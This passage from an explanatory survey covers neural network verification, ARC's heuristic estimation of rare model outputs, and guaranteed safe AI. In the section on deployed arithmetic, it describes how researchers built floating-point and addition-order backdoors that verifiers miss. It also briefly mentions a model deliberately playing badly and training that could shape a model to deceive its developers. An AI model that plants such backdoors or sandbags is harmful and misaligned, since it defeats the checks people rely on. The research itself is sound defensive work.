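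Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove that the property holds if a circuit has to pass the input and patching tests together, the patching region contains the input region, and the possible activations can be freely combined. The last condition is hard to meet. A network with the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1, doesn't meet it, because each unit can reach 1 but no input makes both reach 1 at once.

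When the property does hold, researchers can also use blocking sets to find the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal from the full network destroys faithfulness, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. The smallest collection of parts that meets this requirement is a smallest faithful circuit. In the earlier example, the output unit fires when at least two of the four copies of an input are on. Any three copies form a blocking set, and two copies are the fewest that include a member of every such set. If researchers find only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower limit on the circuit's size.

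### Certified circuits in practice

The researchers tested their methods on four small vision networks, using the verifier α,β-CROWN. The circuits were made up of single units in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Most circuits had to explain the network's output on three test images of the same class and on all images within a small distance of them. For comparison, they also searched for circuits by checking only the three images, which took less than a third of a second on average.

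| Network | Parts | Parts in unverified circuit | Of these circuits, robust | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

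Most of the unverified circuits failed on some input near the images they were supposed to explain, and adding a few parts usually fixed this. All the certified circuits are robust by construction, because the method keeps a part whenever the verifier can't certify the circuit without it.

The failure rates depend heavily on the definition of agreement. In the three classification networks, the standard test compares only the correct class's score, so a certified circuit could choose a different label if another class's score rose. For the digit network, the researchers also tried requiring the correct class to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up. By that standard, 73 per cent of the unverified circuits were robust, although they had only about five parts.

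Larger regions make the circuits less informative because the circuits include more of the network. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit contained 29 of the 34 units.

With patching, certified circuits for CIFAR-10 needed 66 of the 72 filters and took about 90 minutes each. Of the circuits found by setting the other filters to zero, 46 per cent passed the patching test, compared with 33 per cent of those found by setting them to their average activations. These rates exclude the 31 per cent of cases in which the verifier timed out, so the true rates could be considerably higher or lower.

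The researchers looked for the smallest possible circuits by searching for blocking sets of up to three units on single images of digits, which took thousands of queries per image. Some circuits from the simpler search were as small as the lower limit allowed.

The certificates don't explain why a circuit needs a particular part. For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the unverified circuit lacked. When the picture was slightly altered, this was the only first-layer filter in the circuit that had a strong positive response where most of the alteration was. The researchers suggest that the filter may stabilise the signal there, but this is an interpretation of one image, and the verifier did not check it.

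### Combining the two approaches

A certified circuit could, in principle, also shorten later proofs. If a circuit's output is always within 0.1 of the network's and never exceeds 1.4, the network's output never exceeds 1.5. But certifying the circuit already requires the verifier to analyse the full network over the same region, so the circuit saves work only if researchers use it to prove several properties. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues save work from the first proof, because they replace calculations on the full network with ones that take less compute.

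Both approaches have been applied only to networks far simpler than a language model. The network that finds the largest number has no layer normalisation and lacks the feedforward layers that normally follow attention. The digit classifier has about 10,500 parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as an open problem to get useful bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds further noise.

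Gross and colleagues argue that the obstacles to such proofs are obstacles to understanding networks. The claim is plausible for the copying part of their own network, because they could not work out how its matrices produce the copying or shorten that part of the proof much. The claim is less convincing for structureless errors. If these errors cancel for no reason that anyone could state briefly, a researcher could understand everything that can be briefly explained about a network and still have no short proof of how it behaves.

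## Estimates in place of proofs (2022 to 2026)

A proof has to allow for the worst way a network's structureless errors could combine, even if they almost certainly cancel. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it no longer insists on proof. Its researchers want to calculate estimates from a network's weights. They would assume that two parts of the calculation are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then correct the estimate.

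### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often reason this way about questions they cannot settle. One example involves twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, about 5.2 numbers in every thousand would start a pair.

But whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime are related. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 10.5. Neither number can be a multiple of 3 either. One n in three meets this condition, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate falls to 7.9. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 6.9, which is close to the actual frequency. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

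In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could reason like this. Their heuristic estimator would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. New arguments can move the guess in either direction, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns. A selective choice of arguments can therefore easily skew the guess. Someone who presented only the correction for odd numbers would leave it at 10.5. The paper's main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts intuitively valid arguments but not spurious ones. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), heuristic arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but few researchers have tried to formalise their rules.

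### Outputs too rare to sample

Estimates of this kind would be most useful for failures too rare to show up in tests. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs may never appear in training but could occur after deployment, when a model processes far more inputs and some users search for failures.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how well different methods estimate such probabilities. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial sources of text, such as random Python tokens that end with a colon. For each model and source, they picked 256 tokens, each of which the model ranks first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would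 almost always return zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output and then corrects for the change. If an input comes up once in 100 million draws from the original distribution and once in 100 from the new one, each appearance counts as a millionth of a hit, which keeps the average right. One method adjusts each token separately, and the other searches for combinations of tokens.

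Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence. It splits each final activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples, then combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

Both importance sampling methods beat the decomposition on average. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while searching for combinations worked better on the larger ones. The decomposition beat a simple Gaussian extrapolation, which was barely better than always guessing the same number.

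Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop methods like the decomposition, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that string a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also much like ordinary adversarial training, since both train on failures found by search.

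Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how the methods were scored. Wu and Hilton's loss for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, compared with only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and that the decomposition tends to overestimate their probabilities because uncorrelated quantities need not be independent.

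For example, suppose a and b are each nonzero on one input in a thousand, but never on the same input. When nonzero, each is equally likely to be 3 or −3. They are uncorrelated, and a + b never reaches 6. Treating them as independent gives a + b = 6 on one input in four million.

Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages, each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies their probabilities. For example, eight stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give one in 100 million. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the method beat the decomposition on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The decomposition could do better with much heavier penalties for underestimates, because it tends to overestimate.

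### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center adopted a general standard for its estimators, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture about any network architecture M with parameters θ that takes a context c and an input x. The conjecture holds that each architecture has an estimator G, and each choice of θ has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

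1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. On average over random contexts, the squared error of G(θ, π, c, ε) as an estimate of the network's mean output over x is at most ε² times the variance of that output.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, a sampler runs the network 10,000 times, and its expected squared error is 1/10,000 of the variance. In an earlier version without contexts, π could simply contain the answer. Adding contexts prevents this because a short explanation can't list the answers for a vast number of them.

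"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the estimate may never rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no grounds for extending the result to the inputs it has not tried. If the network does always return 1, the explanation has to include the reason.

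The explanation doesn't have to account for everything. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits depends only on the first ten, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would be that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator would then run the 1,024 cases, or as many as it has time for, and count each case it hasn't run as one half.

Knowledge of structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the failure would take about 10¹⁸. The Center therefore expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which are highly structured.

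The explanation only serves as input to the estimator, so no human has to read it, and it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. Christiano gives the example of a chess program in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), his post about coming back to lead the Center. With a good explanation, the estimator could calculate how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing games would take. If the program sometimes deliberately played badly, the calculated chance of winning would fall in those positions, but the output wouldn't show that the bad play was deliberate.

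### Passing distributions through a network

The Center's main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary layered networks with L hidden layers of n units each. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the weights are Gaussian with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives one network's weights and has to estimate that network's average output without running it on any input.

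The algorithm approximates the distribution of activations in each layer and summarises it by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Exact formulas give the cumulants of a weighted sum from those of its inputs. For the nonlinear step, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs.

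Here is one layer in the version that tracks only the first two orders. Two hidden units receive

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Each then passes through a ReLU. For the covariance r of two such units, the expansion gives

0.25r + 0.08r² + …

The algorithm keeps only the first term, 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU, estimated | After the ReLU, exact |
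|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each unit | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each unit | 1 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Covariance | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.180 |

The variances are exact because the algorithm calculates them separately. If it used only the first term of the series for them too, it would get 0.25 instead of 0.341. In a wide random network, two different units typically have a covariance of only about 1/√n, so the omitted r² term is tiny, but a unit's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate variance calculation and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

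Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two activations. The estimated variance of h₁ − h₂ is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If h₁ − h₂ were Gaussian, the unit's mean would be 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246. The true mean is 0.178. Most of the error comes from the Gaussian assumption, because h₁ − h₂ is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens on about 35 per cent of inputs. The assumption is much more accurate in a wide network, where each unit sums hundreds of small contributions. Tracking third- and fourth-order cumulants reduces the remaining error.

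### Error and cost compared with sampling

With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is at most about 1/n². Wu and colleagues proved these results for polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, but the evidence for ReLUs is experimental.

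In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Their error appears to grow with depth L roughly as Lᴷ, while sampling's error doesn't grow. In narrow networks, tracking higher-order cumulants could make the estimates worse. The existing code for the method is also inefficient enough that sampling often takes less time in practice.

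To test estimates of rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold unit that fires when its input exceeds 3, so that its average output is the probability of firing. They compared the third-order algorithm with plain sampling using 5,695 samples, which takes about the same computation. For events rarer than one in 5,695, plain sampling was worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000. It beat the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower, where no method did much better than guessing zero.

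Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can use them for training. Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16, without running either on any input. Ordinary training with samples was slightly more efficient, possibly because random sampling errors average out over many training steps, whereas the estimator's errors may all be in the same direction.

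### Trained weights

Nobody has shown that the method works on trained networks, and it probably won't work unchanged, because training can create dependencies between units that low-order cumulants miss completely. Suppose nine independent units each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a tenth outputs their product. Any nine of the ten are then independent, so every cumulant up to the ninth order is the same as if all ten were independent. But the product of all ten is always 1, and an estimator that tracked only the first four orders would estimate its average as 0.

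The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges the problem and compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, so that it identifies the high-order cumulants that have become important. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, though according to the post this doesn't quite work as stated. By late 2025, the Center had also used a method other than cumulant propagation to make partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

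Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) therefore proposes to record structure while training creates it. A version of the matching sampling principle makes this precise by requiring that an algorithm can find the explanation in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the compute needed for training, and an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would gain little from it.

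### Errors without warning

An estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of error. The bounds in compact proofs remain valid even if the explanation behind them is mistaken, and randomised smoothing comes with a known probability of error. An estimate based on presumed independence has neither safeguard. For example, if an output of 1 means a catastrophe, the mechanistic estimator would still give a probability near zero after 100 catastrophes in 100 trials, until someone supplied the explanation.

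*A Mike's-Eye View* states that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". It responds with the no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that whenever a presumption of independence fails badly, there is a structural reason, and adding that reason to the explanation will repair the estimate. Even if the conjecture is true, the estimator doesn't detect when a reason is missing.

The estimator also doesn't check the explanation it receives. *Competing with sampling* argues that it doesn't have to, because the procedure that produces explanations would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness of training. The post also considers checking impractical, since it could multiply the running time by the number of parameters. But an average guarantee is weaker than a worst-case one, because the estimate could still be far off for the network a developer deploys.

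### Next steps and odds

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve the estimators for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. One early entry shows that beating plain sampling doesn't require any understanding of a network. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference, using the same set of test points for every network.

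The larger plan is to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe during training and adjust the weights to reduce it. This requires explanations for trained networks and a way to handle real data, which don't follow a known formula. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests learning the distribution of inputs from samples but still analysing the model mechanistically, on the grounds that training might shape a model to deceive its developers, whereas nature is under no such pressure. The plan also requires a precise definition of a good outcome, which the post calls the most neglected part of the research.

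In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. The method can keep up with training only if the second bet holds. The Center cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and he says that explaining those in AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks, would be a huge milestone. He puts the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within six to twelve months.

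## From a proved network to a safe system (2023 to 2026)

Suppose a verifier reports that a network that steers a car meets its specification. The passengers are safe only if the car's computer calculates the function that the verifier analysed and the verifier is free of bugs. The specification must also rule out the accidents that people care about, and road conditions must match its assumptions. Any of these conditions can fail even if the mathematics behind the proof is correct.

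### Rounding on the deployed machine

A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only even ones. If it adds 1 to 16,777,216, it rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The order of a sum therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

With 64 bits, both sums give 1, because the same problem starts only at 2⁵³.

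Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums whose results depend on rounding to build backdoors that verifiers miss. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and added a unit that calculates ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴, the point at which 32-bit arithmetic starts rounding whole numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic the unit outputs 1 and the network works normally. In 32-bit arithmetic it outputs 0, which activates extra wiring that changes the network's answers. The network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly with 64 bits and 0.11 per cent with 32.

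Other backdoors depended on the order of addition. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images they process at once (the batch size). Szász and colleagues built three networks with such backdoors and ran them in eight environments, which differed in software library, type of processor and batch size. One network was 98.11 per cent accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11 per cent accurate when the same type of processor, running the same software, handled one at a time.

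They then gave the networks to ten verifier setups, including several versions of β-CROWN, and asked for proofs of robustness on 100 images.

| Order-dependent backdoor | Environments that activated it | Verifier setups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

All ten setups also missed a backdoor that depended on precision. (For the one setup that calculated in 32 bits, the researchers reversed the trigger.)

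The hardest backdoor uses a unit that adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512 without rounding. An interval verifier that adds in this order widens its bounds only when it has to round, so it computes a range containing only 512. But if a machine starts with ω, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum ends at 0, which activates the backdoor. None of the eight environments added in that order, but another might.

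Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds computed in one order don't always contain the results of other orders. A verifier could get a sound lower bound by using the order that produces the smallest result, but sorting the numbers by size doesn't always give that order. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

Training is very unlikely to produce a unit like this by accident, so the attack matters most when a buyer doesn't trust the network's supplier. Rounding also has smaller effects in networks nobody has tampered with. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the same input produced slightly different outputs and the property's limit lay between them.

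Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. If a machine always adds in the same order, with known precision and rounding rules, a verifier can follow that order and prove something about the network as it runs. The network could also use fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. Either approach seems more practical for a small controller on a dedicated chip than for a language model spread over many graphics processors.

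### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are themselves large programs, and some of their "holds" verdicts are false. Kaulen and colleagues evaluated the 2025 results under two rules. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine. The second also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. The number of incorrect results depended heavily on the rule:

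| Tool | Exact rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These figures also include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. SobolBox accounts for most of the errors, which is expected because it bases its answers on samples and its developer calls its "holds" answers unsound.

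In total, 433 "holds" verdicts counted as correct under the first rule and incorrect under the second. Some may be true, since a counterexample that only nearly violates a property doesn't refute it. Others may be false, because a real counterexample could have failed on the organisers' machine due to rounding. The results don't show how many are true.

A false "holds" can also go undetected under both rules. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool had found a counterexample to contradict these claims, which later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

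Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by planting counterexamples and keeping them secret:

1. They generated random inputs with random labels. For half of them, they chose a second point inside the region that the verifier would have to check, and gave it a different label.
2. They trained a network to give the wrong label at the planted point, but only by a small margin, and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region.
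3. They attacked the finished network from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and used a second set of attacks as well. They discarded every planted counterexample for which an attack succeeded.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input, although the allowed changes were 0.2 and 0.5. A search that takes larger steps can easily miss them.

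Any proof of robustness for these regions is false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced up to ten false proofs, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none.

The first two tools failed for the same reason. Some of the networks contain average pooling, a layer that slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the windows overlapped, the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the connection to a commercial solver.

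Agreement between tools can be weak evidence when they share a library. If two verifiers use the same code to compute bounds, an error in that code will affect both, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal it.

In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, whose developer describes it as an early implementation. They listed none for Vibecheck, the verifier two people created with an AI programming tool. That is a good sign, but with the same limitation as every other clean record in the competition.

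### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead provide a proof along with its verdict. For the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the specification y ≤ 1.5, the proof could split the inputs at x = 1 and show that a violation on either side would imply 1.5 < 1.

For larger networks, each case ends in a list of linear inequalities, and the proof gives a multiplier for each one. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. If the sum is impossible, such as 1.5 < 1, the case contains no counterexample. Finding the split and the multipliers may take days, but checking them requires only arithmetic and a test that the cases cover the whole region. The checker can therefore be a short program that uses exact fractions.

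Such a checker would reject false proofs caused by rounding or by bugs in the search. It would catch the pooling error only if it read the network's layers correctly itself. It wouldn't show that the deployed machine adds in the same order, or that 1.5 was the right limit. The proofs can be very large because a hard query may need an exponential number of cases.

Some verifiers already produce checkable proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method works only with a particular verifier. The competition's organisers said in both 2025 and 2026 that requiring proofs of "holds" verdicts was a long-term goal.

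### Networks in a control loop

A correct proof about a single output may not be enough to show that a controller is safe, because each output changes the next input. A cruise control that brakes slightly too little at every step can cause a crash even though no single decision looks dangerous. In closed-loop verification, the specification therefore covers the combined behavior of the network and the machine it controls.

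Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 such problems and four tools that analyse them. In one problem, a car follows another at a speed of about 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly brakes. A network with five layers of 20 units chooses the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay at or above

10 + 1.4 × (the following car's speed).

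At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, and the required distance is about 52 metres. Equations describe how both cars respond to acceleration and air drag.

A tool can check this by following a set of states through time:

1. Start with all allowed positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's output over this set.
3. Use the equations to enclose every state that the cars could reach in the next 0.1 seconds.
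4. Repeat with the new set, and check that none of the sets includes a gap that is too small.

Covering five seconds takes 50 rounds, and any looseness in one round carries over to the next. If each round made the set 5 per cent wider than necessary, the final set would be about 11 times its true width. A tool may therefore fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, even if it can bound the network accurately for a single decision.

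Another problem, VerticalCAS, concerns two aircraft on course for a near collision, which means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Every second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The specification is much closer to the goal of collision avoidance than the separate properties checked for ACAS Xu, but it also requires assumptions about the pilot. When the advice is "clear of conflict", the model allows three vertical accelerations: an eighth of gravity upwards, the same downwards, or none. If that advice lasts ten seconds, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of accelerations. The model also assumes that the aircraft's horizontal speed stays constant and that the intruder keeps to its course, so a proof does not cover an intruder that turns.

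The tools do not always analyse the same system. Most controllers in the competition measure the state at fixed intervals and hold their output until the next measurement. The tool immrax only supports controllers that respond continuously, so its developers apply it to a continuous version of each problem. A proof for that version doesn't show that a car is safe when its controller reacts only every 0.1 seconds.

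### Safety without a time limit

A proof that covers only a system's first five seconds leaves its safety after that uncertain. For some systems, a safety certificate proves safety for unlimited time by identifying a set of safe states that the system can never leave.

Suppose x measures how far a vehicle is from the middle of its lane, and the vehicle leaves the lane if x goes beyond 1 or −1. In each step the controller N adds a correction, and wind adds a disturbance w of at most 0.4 in either direction:

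next x = x + N(x) + w.

Suppose a verifier proves that x + N(x) stays between −0.4 and 0.4 whenever x is between −0.8 and 0.8. Even with the strongest wind, the next x is then also between −0.8 and 0.8. By induction, a vehicle that starts in this range stays there forever, so the verifier has to answer only one query about the network.

The cersyve benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, contains certificates of this kind for nine control tasks. Each certificate is itself a neural network, and the benchmark combines it with the controller and the equations of motion into one larger network. An ordinary verifier can then check both properties. Because the tasks have only two to six state variables, it can check them for all states within stated limits instead of only a small region around one example.

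The guarantee holds only if the wind stays within the assumed limit. If N(x) is −0.5x, two gusts of 0.6 can move the vehicle from 0.8 to 1.0 and then to 1.1, outside the lane. The verifier cannot determine whether such gusts occur on a particular road, so someone has to measure the wind there.

### Specifications in engineering and aviation

Engineers can specify what a network must do if the right answer is defined independently of the network. For example, some databases use a network to predict where a record is stored. The database contains each record's true position, so a specification can require the prediction to be within a certain distance of it. In another benchmark, networks predict settings for an electricity grid. Physics provides the specification, because power flows must balance at every junction and no line may carry more than its limit. The designers concede, though, that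 the changes in demand they test don't exactly follow physical laws.

Aviation has stricter requirements, because authorities must approve safety-critical functions before an aircraft can use them. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a benchmark to the competition to give verification researchers a realistic example. The benchmark's three networks use hundreds of sensor readings taken during flight to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Such estimates could help airlines replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and could inform pilots about the aircraft's condition.

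Collins proposed three types of property:

- **Robustness.** The estimate must not change too much if 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5 to 40 per cent.
- **Monotonicity.** The estimate must move in the expected direction if readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent.
- **If-then rules.** If the readings fall within certain ranges, the estimate must fall within a certain range too.

None of these defines the correct lifetime for every history of readings, and nobody could write such a definition. The first two types apply only near particular examples from the test data. Even for a single mechanical part, the specification describes only some signs of a good estimate.

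Collins presents these checks as one step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. In April 2023, it published a report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on formal methods for this purpose. A proof of all three properties would be useful evidence for a certification authority, but it wouldn't show that the network's estimates are accurate or that maintenance crews use them properly.

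A rule such as "do no harm" is much harder to state formally for a language model. The cruise control's forbidden set contains every combination of speed and gap that breaks one inequality. A language model outputs text, and whether a text causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A dose of medicine that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child. A verifier can work with a list of forbidden sentences, but harmful advice can avoid every sentence on the list. A specification of harm itself needs a model of what happens after the output.

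### Guaranteed safe AI

Several researchers have proposed building that model. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that people should control advanced AI by means of mathematically proven safety. The following year, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including both of them, set out a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model W, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world
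- a specification S, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets S if the world behaves as W describes.

The guarantee can be probabilistic, with the verifier proving that, according to W, the chance of breaking S is at most ε. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple started.

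Closed-loop verification already has the same structure. In the cruise control example, the equations of motion are the world model, the minimum gap is the specification, and the tool that tracks sets of states is the verifier. The proposal would extend this from systems with a few state variables to systems that write software, design medicines or run infrastructure.

The proof may only need to cover what the AI produces, not the AI's network. In Omohundro's proposal, an untrusted AI submits a program or design with a proof that it meets its specification. A small trusted checker examines the proof, and people use the output only if the proof is valid. The AI's weights can remain opaque. This avoids the difficulty of analysing learned representations, but safety then depends entirely on W, S and the checker.

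If the chance that the world model W is wrong in some relevant way is δ, the total chance of breaking S can be as high as δ + ε. With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a hundred, the total can still be about one in a hundred, and a stronger proof would reduce only ε.

### Whether a world model can be good enough

Andrew Dickson objected to these proposals in 2024, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. If he is right, nobody could prove, for example, that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless to people.

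Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give a complete formal account of the laws that govern ordinary life. Engineers also have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some researchers are translating scientific models into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Other participants doubted that the fundamental laws would help much. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen an experiment with water, could hardly predict how water freezes under high pressure. To derive such predictions from the laws, physicists choose different approximations for each application, often with the help of measurements. One defender of Omohundro's view of physics answered that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and can check whether it matters, but he thought the critics were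 probably right about formal verification.

The critics have the stronger case here, because a proof needs a model that a computer can calculate with, and the fundamental laws are far too complicated to use that way for any large system. Engineers add safety margins to cover what their models omit. A proof can include such a margin, like the limit on the wind in the lane example, but experimental evidence has to justify its size. Engineers have a lot of that evidence for bridges and circuits, but very little for the effects of a new organism.

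Some world models are trained networks. One benchmark in the competition, on the stability of a drone's controller, replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. In another, a network uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Since nobody can list all possible images, the benchmark puts an image generator in front of the controller. The generator makes each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce from the allowed values of these inputs, but a real camera could record fog or another vehicle that the generator never produces. These substitutes make verification possible, but the proof is about a learned approximation of the world, and somebody still has to test its accuracy on samples.

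### Whether anyone can specify harm

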